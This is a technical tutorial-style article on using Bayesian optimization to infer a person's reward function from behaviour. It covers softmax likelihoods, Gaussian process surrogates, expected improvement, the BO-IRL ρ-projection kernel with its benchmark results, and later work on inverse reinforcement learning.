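# Bayesian optimization for inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour

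## The inference problem and how Bayesian optimization works

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the lowest or highest point of a function when each value takes a lot of time or money to get. It fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate to the handful of values already known, and uses that model to pick the next point to try. One use is inferring what a person wants from their behaviour.

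Suppose a program records a commuter's drives to work. On some mornings she takes a short route with several left turns across traffic, and on others a longer route with hardly any. The program must estimate how many extra minutes she would drive to avoid a left turn, so that it can suggest good routes in a town where she has never driven.

In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) worked on nearly this problem, using the road network of Börlange in Sweden. They described the network as 20,199 situations, each pairing the road link a driver is on with the link she has just left, so that they could tell which way she turned. The driver's preference was a weighted sum of travel time, the kind of turn, a fixed penalty for every link, and a penalty for U-turns. They set the U-turn penalty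 in advance, leaving three weights to find.

Three weights is a very small number for this field. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Bayesian optimization suits problems with only a few parameters, where each guess at their values takes a lot of computation to check.

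### From a reward to a likelihood

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the commuter, a state is her position on the network and an action is her choice of the next link. The reward function R(s, a; θ) assigns each step a number representing how much she values it, and the reward parameters θ are its weights. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

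Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function a person was pursuing from demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions) and the decision process without its reward. Ordinary planning, by contrast, starts from a reward function and produces a policy. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to Stuart Russell in 1998, and essentially the same problem to Kalman's 1964 work on "inverse optimal control".

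To go backwards, the program needs a human model, an assumed link from reward to behaviour. Perfect rationality is a poor choice, because a single absent-minded morning would then rule out the commuter's true reward altogether. Most work uses the softmax rule instead, also called the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), where the sum is over all actions a′ available in s.

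Q(s, a; θ) is the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The noise parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Economists have a derivation for this rule, so it is more than a convenience. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person always takes the best action, and her reward for each action includes a small random component that she can see and the observer cannot, such as a bad mood about one street. If these components follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, her choices look to the observer exactly like softmax choices, with β equal to one over the scale of the hidden components. Q in this derivation also accounts for the hidden components she will meet later, so it differs slightly from the Q of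 a plain optimal planner.

An invented example shows how the rule turns a guess about the reward into a likelihood. The commuter has two routes, one that takes 12 minutes with four left turns and one that takes 15 minutes with one left turn. Suppose each minute lowers her reward by 1 and each left turn lowers it by w. The reward for the longer route is then higher by 3w − 3. With β = 0.5, she takes the longer route with probability 0.82 if w = 2 and 0.32 if w = 0.5. Suppose she takes it on four mornings out of five. The likelihood of that record is 0.82⁴ × 0.18, or about 0.082, if w = 2, and about 0.0072 if w = 0.5. The record is therefore about eleven times as likely if w = 2 as if w = 0.5.

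Longer records work the same way, with one factor for each recorded step. Because the product soon becomes very small, most methods use its negative logarithm as a loss, L(θ) = −Σ log P(a | s, θ), where lower is better. In the example, the two losses are 2.5 and 4.9. The transition probabilities don't affect the comparison because they are the same whatever she wants.

The estimated penalty for a left turn depends on β. With only those two routes on record, the best-fitting penalty is 1.9 minutes if β = 0.5 and 1.2 minutes if β = 2, and the two fits are equally good. The program must either set β in advance or observe her choices between routes that trade time against turns at other rates.

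Softmax over single actions is one of several models of human behaviour. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list others: the maximum entropy model, which makes the probability of a whole trip proportional to the exponential of its total reward; models of a person who is rational apart from rare slips; and explicit models of irrationality. Each model uses a different likelihood in the same inference method.

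### Why each likelihood is expensive

With two routes, one can read the Q-values off the page. On a real network, the value of turning left now depends on the best thing to do afterwards, and that depends on the best thing to do after that. The Q-values have to satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a; θ) = R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′; θ), with the sum over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

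A standard way to solve it is to start from a guess and apply the equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. Rawat and Rust give the number of operations in one such sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a problem the size of Börlange, with six actions, that is about 2.4 billion operations. In a road network of this size, a sweep needs only about 120,000 updates, because each move leads to exactly one place. But with γ = 0.99, it takes nearly 700 sweeps to shrink the initial error a thousandfold.

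A computer can easily solve the task once, but the solution holds for only one value of θ. Slightly increasing the penalty for a left turn changes the best continuation throughout the network, so the program must solve the task again before it can calculate how likely the commuter's trips were.

Other tasks require far more computation than the road example. A task with six continuous variables, each divided into 20 steps, has 64 million states. When there is no known formula for the transitions, the program must also train a policy by trial and error for every candidate reward. In a simulated robot-arm task, Balakrishnan and colleagues repeated this training three times per candidate and averaged the likelihoods, because the training is random. Each value of the loss was therefore slow to compute and slightly noisy.

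### Sampling rewards at random

Bayesian inference of rewards is older than the use of Bayesian optimization for it, and does not need it. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads back to that state or on to either of two others. The reward might lie in any of the three. So they asked for a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations:

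P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) × P(θ).

The last factor is the prior, which is the probability assigned to each reward function before observing the person's behaviour. It can be flat, or it can favour rewards that are near zero in most states.

This posterior has no closed form for a realistic task, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. The algorithm starts at a random reward function on a grid and, at each step, picks a neighbouring one at random. If its current policy is still optimal for the neighbour, it keeps that policy; otherwise it updates the policy with a few planning steps. It always moves to the neighbour if the neighbour is more probable. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by that of the current reward function. The constant that would make the probabilities sum to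 one is hard to compute, but it cancels in this ratio. Over a long enough run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability.

Averaging the samples gives an estimate of the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir showed has the smallest expected squared error. They also proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward does at least as well, in expectation over the posterior, as any other single policy. They distrusted the most probable reward because these posteriors tend to have several separate peaks. Later work kept the basic method. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, combines a flat prior, the softmax likelihood and random sampling, and takes either the mean or the most probable reward from the samples.

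The walk reuses earlier plans but picks the next neighbour at random, and Bajgar and colleagues point out that the original method may need to solve the planning problem thousands of times. They avoid this by sampling Q-values and computing the rewards from them. Computing Q-values from rewards is hard, but once Q is known, the Bellman equation gives R with simple arithmetic. The 2026 method by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues also computes rewards from Q-values, but it replaces sampling with a faster approximation and learns from the raw screen images of video games.

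Bayesian optimization cuts the cost in a different way. It leaves the planner as it is and tries to call it less often.

### Choosing the next trial

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as suited to functions with up to about 20 inputs and no available derivatives, where each evaluation takes minutes or hours and at most a few hundred evaluations are possible. The loss L(θ) fits this description well when θ has few components.

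Bayesian optimization starts by evaluating the function at a few scattered points and fitting a surrogate, a quick-to-compute model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried point. An acquisition function uses those two numbers to score the untried points. The program evaluates the real function at the point with the best score, refits the surrogate, and repeats these steps until it reaches its evaluation limit.

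The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions with the property that the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Let y be the values observed so far and m the value expected before seeing any data. Let K be the table of kernel values between the points already tried, k(x) the list of kernel values between those points and a new point x, and τ² the variance of the noise. Then the prediction at x is normal, with

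mean μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The mean starts at m and moves towards the observed values, most strongly near the points where they were observed. The variance starts at its prior level and shrinks near those points. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on which points the program has evaluated, not on the values observed there.

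The kernel determines how much an observation at one input affects predictions at another. A common choice is the radial basis function, k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), where s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is a length over which values stay similar. Suppose the only input is w, the penalty for a left turn in minutes, with prior mean m = 12, s = 3 and ℓ = 1, and a single trial at w = 2 gave a loss of exactly 10. At w = 2.5 the Gaussian process predicts a loss of 10.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4. At w = 5 it predicts 12.0 with a standard deviation of 3.0, the same as the prior to one decimal place, because the trial has almost no effect on predictions that far away.

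Programs usually fit s and ℓ to the observed values. The kernel's shape imposes a stronger assumption, that nearby inputs give similar outputs and distant ones need not. This assumption can fail for reward parameters because two distant settings of θ may lead to identical behaviour, so BO-IRL, the algorithm of Balakrishnan and colleagues, uses a purpose-built kernel.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Jonas Močkus proposed it in the 1970s, and Jones and colleagues made it popular in 1998. When the aim is to minimise, a trial counts as an improvement if its value falls below the lowest so far, as *Profile Bayesian Optimization for Expensive Computer Experiments* (2025) spells out. The size of the improvement is the gap, or zero if there is none. The true value at x is still unknown, so the program takes the average over the Gaussian process's prediction. With b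 for the lowest loss so far, this average has an exact formula:

EI(x) = (b − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (b − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

For example, suppose that at one step the best loss so far is 10, and the program is comparing two candidate settings of the reward parameters.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
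|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss μ | 9.5 | 11 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.5 | 3 |
| z | 1 | −0.33 |
| Φ(z) | 0.841 | 0.369 |
| φ(z) | 0.242 | 0.377 |
| Expected improvement | 0.5 × 0.841 + 0.5 × 0.242 = 0.54 | −1 × 0.369 + 3 × 0.377 = 0.76 |

The program tries B first, although B's predicted loss is higher than the best loss so far, 10. A has an 84 percent chance of beating 10, but would improve on it by only 0.64 on average if it did. B has a 37 percent chance, but would improve on it by 2.1 on average. The program solves the routing task with B's parameters, computes the loss on the commuter's trips and adds the result to its data. If the loss is 13, the expected improvement near B drops sharply, and the program will probably try A next.

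Confidence bounds make the same trade-off more directly. For a loss, the program picks the point with the smallest lower confidence bound, μ(x) − κσ(x), where κ is a number chosen in advance. To maximise, it picks the largest upper confidence bound, μ(x) + κσ(x). With κ = 2, the lower bounds are 8.5 for A and 5 for B, so the program picks B again. With κ = 0.5, they are 9.25 and 9.5, so it picks A. The choice switches from A to B as κ rises above 0.6. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, call this family optimistic because it treats each uncertain point as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be. These rules have a provable limit on the total loss from poor choices along the way, but a good value of κ is hard to find. They also warn that improvement-based rules can be greedy and settle on a merely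 decent point.

Frazier's derivation of expected improvement assumes that the program has exactly one trial left, observes values without noise, and must return a point it has already tried. None of these assumptions quite holds in the middle of a search with a random planner. Other acquisition functions relax some of them. The knowledge gradient allows the final answer to be a point never tried, and entropy search scores a trial by how much it narrows down the location of the optimum. These alternatives take more computation, and expected improvement remains the usual default.

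### Two places for the Gaussian process

In the worked step, the Gaussian process modelled the loss. Its input was a whole hypothesis about the commuter, and its output was how badly that hypothesis explained her recorded trips. Each trial takes computer time but doesn't involve the commuter, because it uses only trips already recorded.

The Gaussian process can also model the person's utility. The input is then an option, such as a 14-minute route with two left turns, and the output is its latent utility, the value the commuter places on it, which nobody observes directly. Each trial is a question put to her, and she will tolerate only a limited number of them. Frazier's list of expensive functions includes this case. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), for example, uses a Gaussian process over outcomes to learn a person's reward from preference choices.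 Most Bayesian reward models assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, but a Gaussian process allows the reward to be nonlinear, so a fourth left turn might annoy the commuter more than the first one did.

A Gaussian process on the loss and one on the utility represent uncertainty about different things, but they are easy to confuse because both produce a mean and an uncertainty, and both are described with the word "posterior". For the loss, the uncertainty is about the result of a calculation. With unlimited computing, the program could finish that calculation for every θ and remove the uncertainty, but what the commuter wants might still be unclear, since several values of θ could explain her trips equally well. Getting from the loss to the posterior over rewards also requires exponentiating −L(θ), multiplying by the prior and normalising. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*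 (2026) covers the general version of this problem, in which relating the parameters to the data requires a computationally demanding simulation. For the utility, the uncertainty is about the person, and only more evidence from her can reduce it.

A method can use a Gaussian process without being Bayesian optimization. GP-IRL, an earlier method that Balakrishnan and colleagues contrast with their own, represents the reward as a Gaussian process but fits it to a fixed set of demonstrations. It has no acquisition function to choose what to try or what to ask.

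Research that uses Bayesian optimization for this problem follows three approaches. The first searches for reward functions that explain demonstrations. The acquisition function selects reward parameters, a planner solves the task under them, and the resulting loss updates the surrogate. The second fits simulated users to coarse logs, such as a record of how long each task took. It models the mismatch between simulated and real logs with a surrogate, which it uses to choose the next user to simulate. The third models the person's latent utility directly, from comparisons or ratings, and uses the acquisition function to choose the next question.

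## Searching for reward functions that explain demonstrations

A search over the commuter's three weights may find a setting that fits her recorded trips well. If the search had started elsewhere, it might have found a very different setting that fits equally well. A method that returns only one setting doesn't show that other settings may fit equally well.

Balakrishnan and colleagues designed BO-IRL for this situation. They argued that there is often no single correct reward function, so an algorithm should describe the whole set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. The choice within that set matters because two rewards that lead to the same driving in Börlange may lead to different driving in another town. Outside information can narrow the choice, but only if the algorithm has kept more than one candidate. For example, an engineer may know that hardly anyone enjoys waiting to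 turn left, or the program may ask the commuter a question.

Finding the set can also take fairly little computation. Sampling methods such as PolicyWalk take most of their steps in regions they have already evaluated many times, but a few evaluations in each good region are enough to locate it. The search produces a rough map of the loss instead of exact posterior probabilities. It also doesn't need derivatives, so the reward may contain sudden jumps.

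### One round of the search

The simplest test in the BO-IRL paper is Gridworld, a board of 6 × 6 squares on which an agent tries to collect gold coins. The reward for being on a square with n coins is

R(n) = 10 / (1 + exp(−θ₁(n − θ₀))) + θ₂.

This curve climbs from θ₂ to θ₂ + 10 as the number of coins grows. θ₀ sets where the climb happens, θ₁ sets how steep it is, and θ₂ moves the whole curve up or down. The true values were 1.25, 5 and 0, so an empty square is worth 0.02, a square with one coin 2.2 and a square with two coins 9.8. The program has to infer the three parameters from 50 demonstrations of 15 steps each.

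Balakrishnan and colleagues deliberately drew the random starting settings of θ from regions where the loss was high, to make the task harder. Each round then has four steps:

1. The acquisition function, here expected improvement, picks the next θ.
2. A planner works out the policy for the reward R(·; θ). In Gridworld it can do this exactly, because the program knows what each move does.
3. The program uses that policy to compute the loss L(θ) on the demonstrations.
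4. The program adds the pair (θ, L(θ)) to its data and refits the Gaussian process.

Gridworld runs were limited to 100 rounds. At the end, the program has the best θ it tried, all the other settings with their losses, and the fitted Gaussian process, which serves as the map. The second step takes nearly all the computation, so the method's usefulness depends on how few rounds it needs.

### Why ordinary kernels fail

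Balakrishnan and colleagues first tried this with a standard kernel, and the results were poor. The problem is easiest to see with θ₂. Raising it by 4 adds 4 to the reward of every square, which gives the agent no reason to move differently, so the settings (1.25, 5, 0) and (1.25, 5, 4) have exactly the same loss. But a radial basis kernel with length scale 1 gives two points at distance 4 a correlation of exp(−8), or about 0.0003. A trial at the first setting therefore gives the Gaussian process almost no information about the second, and the search may compute another policy only to get the same loss.

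A longer length scale would connect the two settings, but it would also smooth over real differences in θ₀ and θ₁. The paper's kernel has one length scale for all the parameters. A common variant has a separate one for each, and fitting these to the data could have shown that θ₂ has no effect, so the plain kernel was a rather weak baseline in this respect.

Separate lengths wouldn't help much in Börlange, though. The settings with low loss formed slanting bands, because any reward with the right trade-off between travel time and turns explained the trips. Two settings at opposite ends of a band both have low loss, but they are far apart in every parameter.

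### Potential-based shaping

Adding a constant is one case of a much larger family of changes that leave behaviour alone. Give every state s a number φ(s), called its potential (it has nothing to do with the normal curve in the formula for expected improvement). Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

This is called potential-based shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it keeps every optimal policy optimal. The potential is like a deposit that the commuter collects on arriving at a junction and pays back on leaving, so she can't profit from it by changing her route.

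To check this, add up the extra reward over a trip of L steps through states s₀, s₁, …, s_L, discounting as usual:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + γᴸ⁻¹[γφ(s_L) − φ(s_{L−1})].

The first bracket contributes +γφ(s₁) and the second −γφ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²φ(s₂), which the third takes away again. Every potential in the middle of the trip cancels, leaving

γᴸφ(s_L) − φ(s₀).

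The first term shrinks towards zero as the trip gets longer, and the second depends only on where the trip began, which the commuter can't change. So on a very long trip, shaping lowers the total reward by φ(s₀) whichever way she goes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the converse, that if two rewards differ by a fixed amount on all trips from each starting state, then one is a shaped version of the other.

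A person who makes softmax errors also behaves the same way under both rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by φ(s), even for the softened Q-values that allow for later randomness. The softmax rule depends only on differences between the actions' Q-values, so φ(s) cancels.

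Adding a constant c to the reward at each step is shaping with the same potential in every state, φ = −c / (1 − γ). If each of Börlange's 20,199 states had its own potential, there would be 20,199 independent ways to change the reward without changing any trip.

### The ρ-projection

BO-IRL's answer is to measure the distance between two reward functions by how they rate a fixed collection of trips. Take one demonstration τ, and generate M other trajectories by choosing actions at random, with the same starting state and the same number of steps. For a candidate θ, let R_θ(τ) be the total discounted reward along τ. The ρ-projection of θ is

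ρ(θ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / [exp(R_θ(τ)) + Σ exp(R_θ(τ′))], where the sum is over the M random trajectories τ′.

It is the probability that a maximum entropy chooser would pick the demonstration if these trips were the only ones on offer.

If the demonstration has a return (total discounted reward) of 5 under some θ, and three random trips have returns of 3, 3 and 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1, 20.1 and 2.7, so ρ is 148.4 / 191.3, or 0.776. Adding 6 to all four returns multiplies every exponential by e⁶, which leaves ρ unchanged. Shaping also adds the same amount to every return when the trips are long, because they all start in the same state.

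Calculating ρ requires adding up rewards along stored trips but no planning, so the program can do it for thousands of candidates between one slow trial and the next. With K demonstrations, each θ becomes a list of K numbers, and an ordinary radial basis kernel compares the lists. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the result the ρ-RBF kernel. They used ten demonstrations, each with five random trips in Gridworld and 2,000 in Börlange, and kept the same trips throughout a run.

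The cancellation is complete only for infinitely long trips. After 20 steps, the potential of the last state still has 12 percent of its weight if γ = 0.9 and 82 percent if γ = 0.99. Suppose the random trips in the example all end in states whose potential is 2 higher than that of the demonstration's last state. Shaping should leave ρ at 0.776, but with 20-step trips it falls to 0.73 if γ = 0.9 and to 0.40 if γ = 0.99, so the kernel would place two equivalent rewards far apart. With γ = 0.99, the weight takes about 460 steps to drop to 1 percent, whereas the Gridworld demonstrations had 15 steps.

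In two exceptions, the match is exact at any length. The first is when a constant is added to the reward at every step, which is the only effect of changing θ₂ in Gridworld. The second is when the random trips all end where the demonstration ends. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a related condition, that the final states must have potential zero, for tasks that stop after a fixed time.

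Doubling all four returns in the example, to 10, 6, 6 and 2, raises ρ from 0.776 to 0.964, though a perfectly rational agent would behave the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues argued that the projection maps all rewards with the same optimal policy to one point if the maximum entropy model holds. A reviewer of their paper doubted this and gave rescaling as a counterexample. The reviewer was right about the general claim, but this doesn't harm the search. Under the softmax rule with fixed β, a person with doubled rewards makes fewer mistakes, so her demonstrations have a different likelihood. The surrogate has to predict that likelihood, so it should distinguish the two rewards.

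The kernel also depends on a second property, that rewards with nearby projections have similar losses. The paper supports this with the informal argument that a high ρ means the reward ranks the demonstration well above random behaviour. Another reviewer asked for a precise statement of when the property holds and how many random trips it takes, but the published version has neither. The property might fail if no stored trip crosses a certain square. Changing the reward there would then leave ρ the same, even though a large reward on that square would make the demonstrations look like poor choices. This hardly matters when the whole board shares three parameters, but it would matter a great deal if each square had its own.

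The projection also maps bad rewards close together. If the demonstration's return is 10 below that of the best random trip, ρ is at most 0.00005, and if it is 20 below, ρ is smaller still. The kernel treats both values as effectively zero, though the losses may be far apart. This makes the surrogate inaccurate in bad regions but probably speeds up the search, since one bad trial leads the surrogate to predict high losses for all rewards that are bad in the same way.

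### The four tasks

Two of the four tasks, Gridworld and a driving task on the real Börlange road network, had known transitions. Because the true rewards of the drivers in the Börlange dataset are unknown, Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated a driver with weights of −2 for travel time and −1 each for the turn feature and the per-link penalty. They generated 20,000 trips and kept 635 informative ones.

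In the other two tasks, the program had to train each policy by trial and error. In the Point Mass Maze, a ball must get through a maze to a target whose two coordinates are unknown. In Fetch-Reach, a simulated robot arm must move its gripper to a point in space.

On the first three tasks, a run succeeded if the policy for the inferred reward earned as much true reward as the expert did. Each cell gives the number of iterations needed, its spread, and the success rate in brackets. The Matérn kernel is similar to the radial basis function (RBF) kernel but models less smooth functions.

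| Method | Gridworld | Börlange | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL, ρ-RBF kernel | 16.0 ± 15.6 (70%) | 2.0 ± 1.1 (100%) | 51.4 ± 23.1 (80%) |
| BO-IRL, RBF kernel | 30.0 ± 34.4 (50%) | 9.5 ± 6.3 (80%) | 28.0 ± 4 (20%) |
| BO-IRL, Matérn kernel | 22.2 ± 12.2 (60%) | 5.6 ± 3.8 (100%) | 56 ± 29 (20%) |
| Sampling-based Bayesian inference | 630.5 ± 736.9 (80%) | 98 ± 167.4 (80%) | not available |
| Adversarial IRL | 70.4 ± 23.1 (70%) | 80 ± 36.3 (100%) | 90.0 ± 70.4 (80%) |
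| Guided cost learning | 277.5 ± 113.1 (40%) | 375 ± 68.7 (80%) | no successes (0%) |

The clearest result is that BO-IRL needed far fewer iterations than random sampling, 16.0 against 630.5 in Gridworld. Each of the sampler's iterations also involved computationally intensive planning. The sampler succeeded in 80 percent of runs and BO-IRL in 70 percent. All the success rates are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests that each is based on about ten runs, in which case the difference is a single run.

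The iteration counts include only runs that reached the expert's level, so they need to be read together with the success rates. In the maze, the plain RBF kernel looks fastest at 28 iterations, but it succeeded in only 20% of runs, compared with 80% for ρ-RBF. In Gridworld, a failed run uses up all 100 of its trials, so a program that restarted after each failure would need on average about 59 trials per success with ρ-RBF, 89 with the Matérn kernel and 130 with RBF. According to an appendix to the paper, the Matérn kernel did better than ρ-RBF in the maze, but in the table it did worse on both success rate and iteration count.

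These gains can't all come from removing shaping, because only Gridworld has a parameter that adds a constant to every step. In Börlange, the per-link penalty stops at the destination, so raising it changes which route is best. In the maze, the parameters specify a location. The kernel helped in both, presumably because it groups reward functions that give the demonstrations similar scores, whether or not shaping is the reason.

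ρ-RBF lost its advantage on real trips. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested BO-IRL on 54 recorded trips to one destination in Börlange, where they could compare only losses because the true reward was unknown. All versions of BO-IRL found low losses within a few iterations, and ρ-RBF did slightly worse than the plain kernels.

The adversarial methods in the table avoid solving for a full policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the program trains a policy and a reward side by side, giving the policy only a partial update after each change to the reward. Adversarial IRL had exactly the same success rates as BO-IRL with the ρ-RBF kernel on all three tasks. It took more iterations, but each required less computation, and the BO-IRL paper reports no running times, as one reviewer pointed out. Its iterations also used less information in Gridworld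 and Börlange, where it couldn't use the known transitions and had to gather extra trips. BO-IRL has the advantage of providing other candidate rewards, since adversarial IRL and guided cost learning each return only one.

### How good is the map?

In both Gridworld and Börlange, BO-IRL found several separate regions of low loss, including rewards that fitted the demonstrations better than the true one. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the best-fitting reward must fit at least as well, and with limited demonstrations it will nearly always fit slightly better.

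The random sampler put its probability close to the true reward and missed the other regions, which Balakrishnan and colleagues considered a weakness. But the sampler's likelihood treated each action as a softmax choice, while BO-IRL starts from the maximum entropy model of whole trips. One reviewer was still unsure after the authors' reply whether this explained the difference in results.

The maps also use generous thresholds for marking good candidates. They mark rewards whose loss is up to 1 percent above that of the true reward and, with a different symbol, those up to 10 percent above. If the typical action in the Gridworld record has a probability of about one half, the loss for 50 demonstrations of 15 steps is around 500. A reward that is 1 percent worse then has a loss 5 units higher, which makes the demonstrations about 150 times less likely. A reward that is 10 percent worse is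 effectively ruled out. Some of the regions that look equally good on such a map would therefore have almost no posterior probability.

### When a better fit made a worse robot

The reward function for Fetch-Reach has two unknowns, a distance and a penalty. The robot gets zero reward when its gripper is within that distance of the target and the penalty when it is further away. For this task, Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how often the robot reached the target when it followed the policy for the inferred reward.

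The ρ-RBF kernel gave higher success rates than the plain kernels, but the success rate fell in later iterations even as the search found rewards with lower losses. At iteration 11, the best reward required the gripper to come within a small distance of the target, as the task does. By iteration 90, the search had replaced it with a reward that fitted the demonstrations better but used a large distance. Under that reward, anywhere inside a large sphere around the target is as good as the target itself, so a robot can stop well short of the target without losing any reward.

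The paper doesn't explain why the looser reward fitted better, but one possible reason is that a larger sphere makes training easier. A robot that is penalised everywhere except in a tiny sphere rarely enters the sphere by chance, so it may learn a clumsy policy that gives the expert's movements a low probability. If that happened, the loss partly measured how well the training worked, and averaging over three training runs would not remove the bias.

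Something similar happened in the maze. In one run, the search had found a target close to the true one by iteration 4. Between iterations 9 and 20, it moved to targets that were further from the true one but had lower losses, and the ball's performance did not improve.

Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the decline because they knew what the robot was meant to do, and could not have detected it from the loss alone. They concluded that blindly minimising the loss can lead to poor policies, and suggested that people look through the candidates and pick one that makes sense. The Fetch-Reach result is good evidence for their view that an algorithm should return many candidates, since the small-distance reward was still on the list at iteration 90. It is also evidence against the rule they used in their own comparisons, of taking the reward with the lowest loss.

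### Work since 2020

Balakrishnan and colleagues planned to extend BO-IRL to rewards with more parameters and to running several trials at once. The closest later method comes from a neighbouring field, inverse optimization, which infers the goal behind observed decisions that need not form a sequence. Like BO-IRL, *BO4IO* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models the loss with a Gaussian process. It uses a plain Matérn kernel and chooses the next θ to try with a lower confidence bound. The loss is the squared distance between the observed decisions and the ones that a candidate θ predicts. Lu, Hu and colleagues tested the method on problems such as inferring what a cell's metabolism maximises. Each observed decision is a separate problem, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

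Lu and colleagues also used the profile likelihood to provide a principled rule, which BO-IRL's maps lack, for how much worse a candidate may fit before it should be discarded. For the commuter, this would mean fixing the penalty for a left turn at one minute, finding the lowest loss that any setting of the other weights can reach, and repeating this for two minutes, three minutes and so on. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of some value, the trips narrow the penalty to a small range, and a statistical threshold on the rise gives a confidence interval. If the curve stays flat, the trips can't determine the penalty. Computing the curve exactly would take many more runs of the planner, so they read an approximate curve off the surrogate they already had and used the surrogate's uncertainty to give an optimistic and a worst-case interval.

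Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, objected that BO4IO has no full probability model of how decisions arise and no proof that its estimates converge to the true parameters as data accumulate. They returned to random sampling, using two full probability models. In one, the observer records a noisy copy of the best decision. In the other, the person's goal shifts slightly before each decision, and she then chooses perfectly for that goal. They proved that the posterior concentrates on the true parameters under standard conditions, and in their experiments the credible regions contained the true parameters about as often as they should. To fix the scale of θ, they considered only vectors of length 1. This suits their models, in which doubling θ changes no decision, but it would lose information under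 a softmax model with fixed β. Sampling still takes a lot of computation, because under the noisy-copy model each step has to solve the decision problem again for every observation.

In inverse reinforcement learning itself, planning is still the bottleneck for many samplers. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) identifies planning as the reason sampling takes so much computation, and runs the work in parallel to address this. The method also drops BO-IRL's assumption that all the demonstrations come from people with the same reward. If half the drivers hate left turns and half don't mind them, the single reward that best fits all the demonstrations describes neither group accurately.

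Another approach uses tasks whose rewards are already known. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a few demonstrations of the new task with demonstrations and rewards from several training tasks, so that the posterior narrows faster. Bajgar and colleagues note that this still works only on very small problems.

Their own methods infer Q-values first and derive the rewards from them, which removes the repeated planning that BO-IRL is meant to reduce. In 2026 they also tested whether their method's uncertainty estimates were accurate, a kind of check never done on the BO-IRL maps. On 100 random 8 × 8 boards, with five short demonstrations each, the method's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward for 90 percent of the squares. The figure for AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation, was 52 percent, so its intervals were far too narrow. The comparison did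 not include BO-IRL, so there is no direct test of whether searching a small space of rewards still works better than avoiding the planner.

Theorists have studied how much data it takes to recover the whole set of rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour, and their work includes a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists BO-IRL alongside this work and describes research on exploration in inverse reinforcement learning as still fairly limited.

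The newer Q-value methods need a record of individual states and actions, because their likelihood is a product over individual choices. Bayesian optimization needs only a number for how badly each θ fits, which can come from any program that simulates the behaviour and compares it with the record.

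## Inferring goals and limits from coarse logs with simulated users

Alice can drive to work by several routes with different scenery, and the only record of her trips is how long they took. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from summary data*, used this example to show what the usual methods can't do. BO-IRL needs the probability of every recorded action, and Alice's record contains no actions. People can often infer why a colleague always takes 20 minutes over a 14-minute drive by imagining what might make the detour worthwhile. A program can similarly simulate an Alice with particular tastes, time her commutes and compare the times with the real ones.

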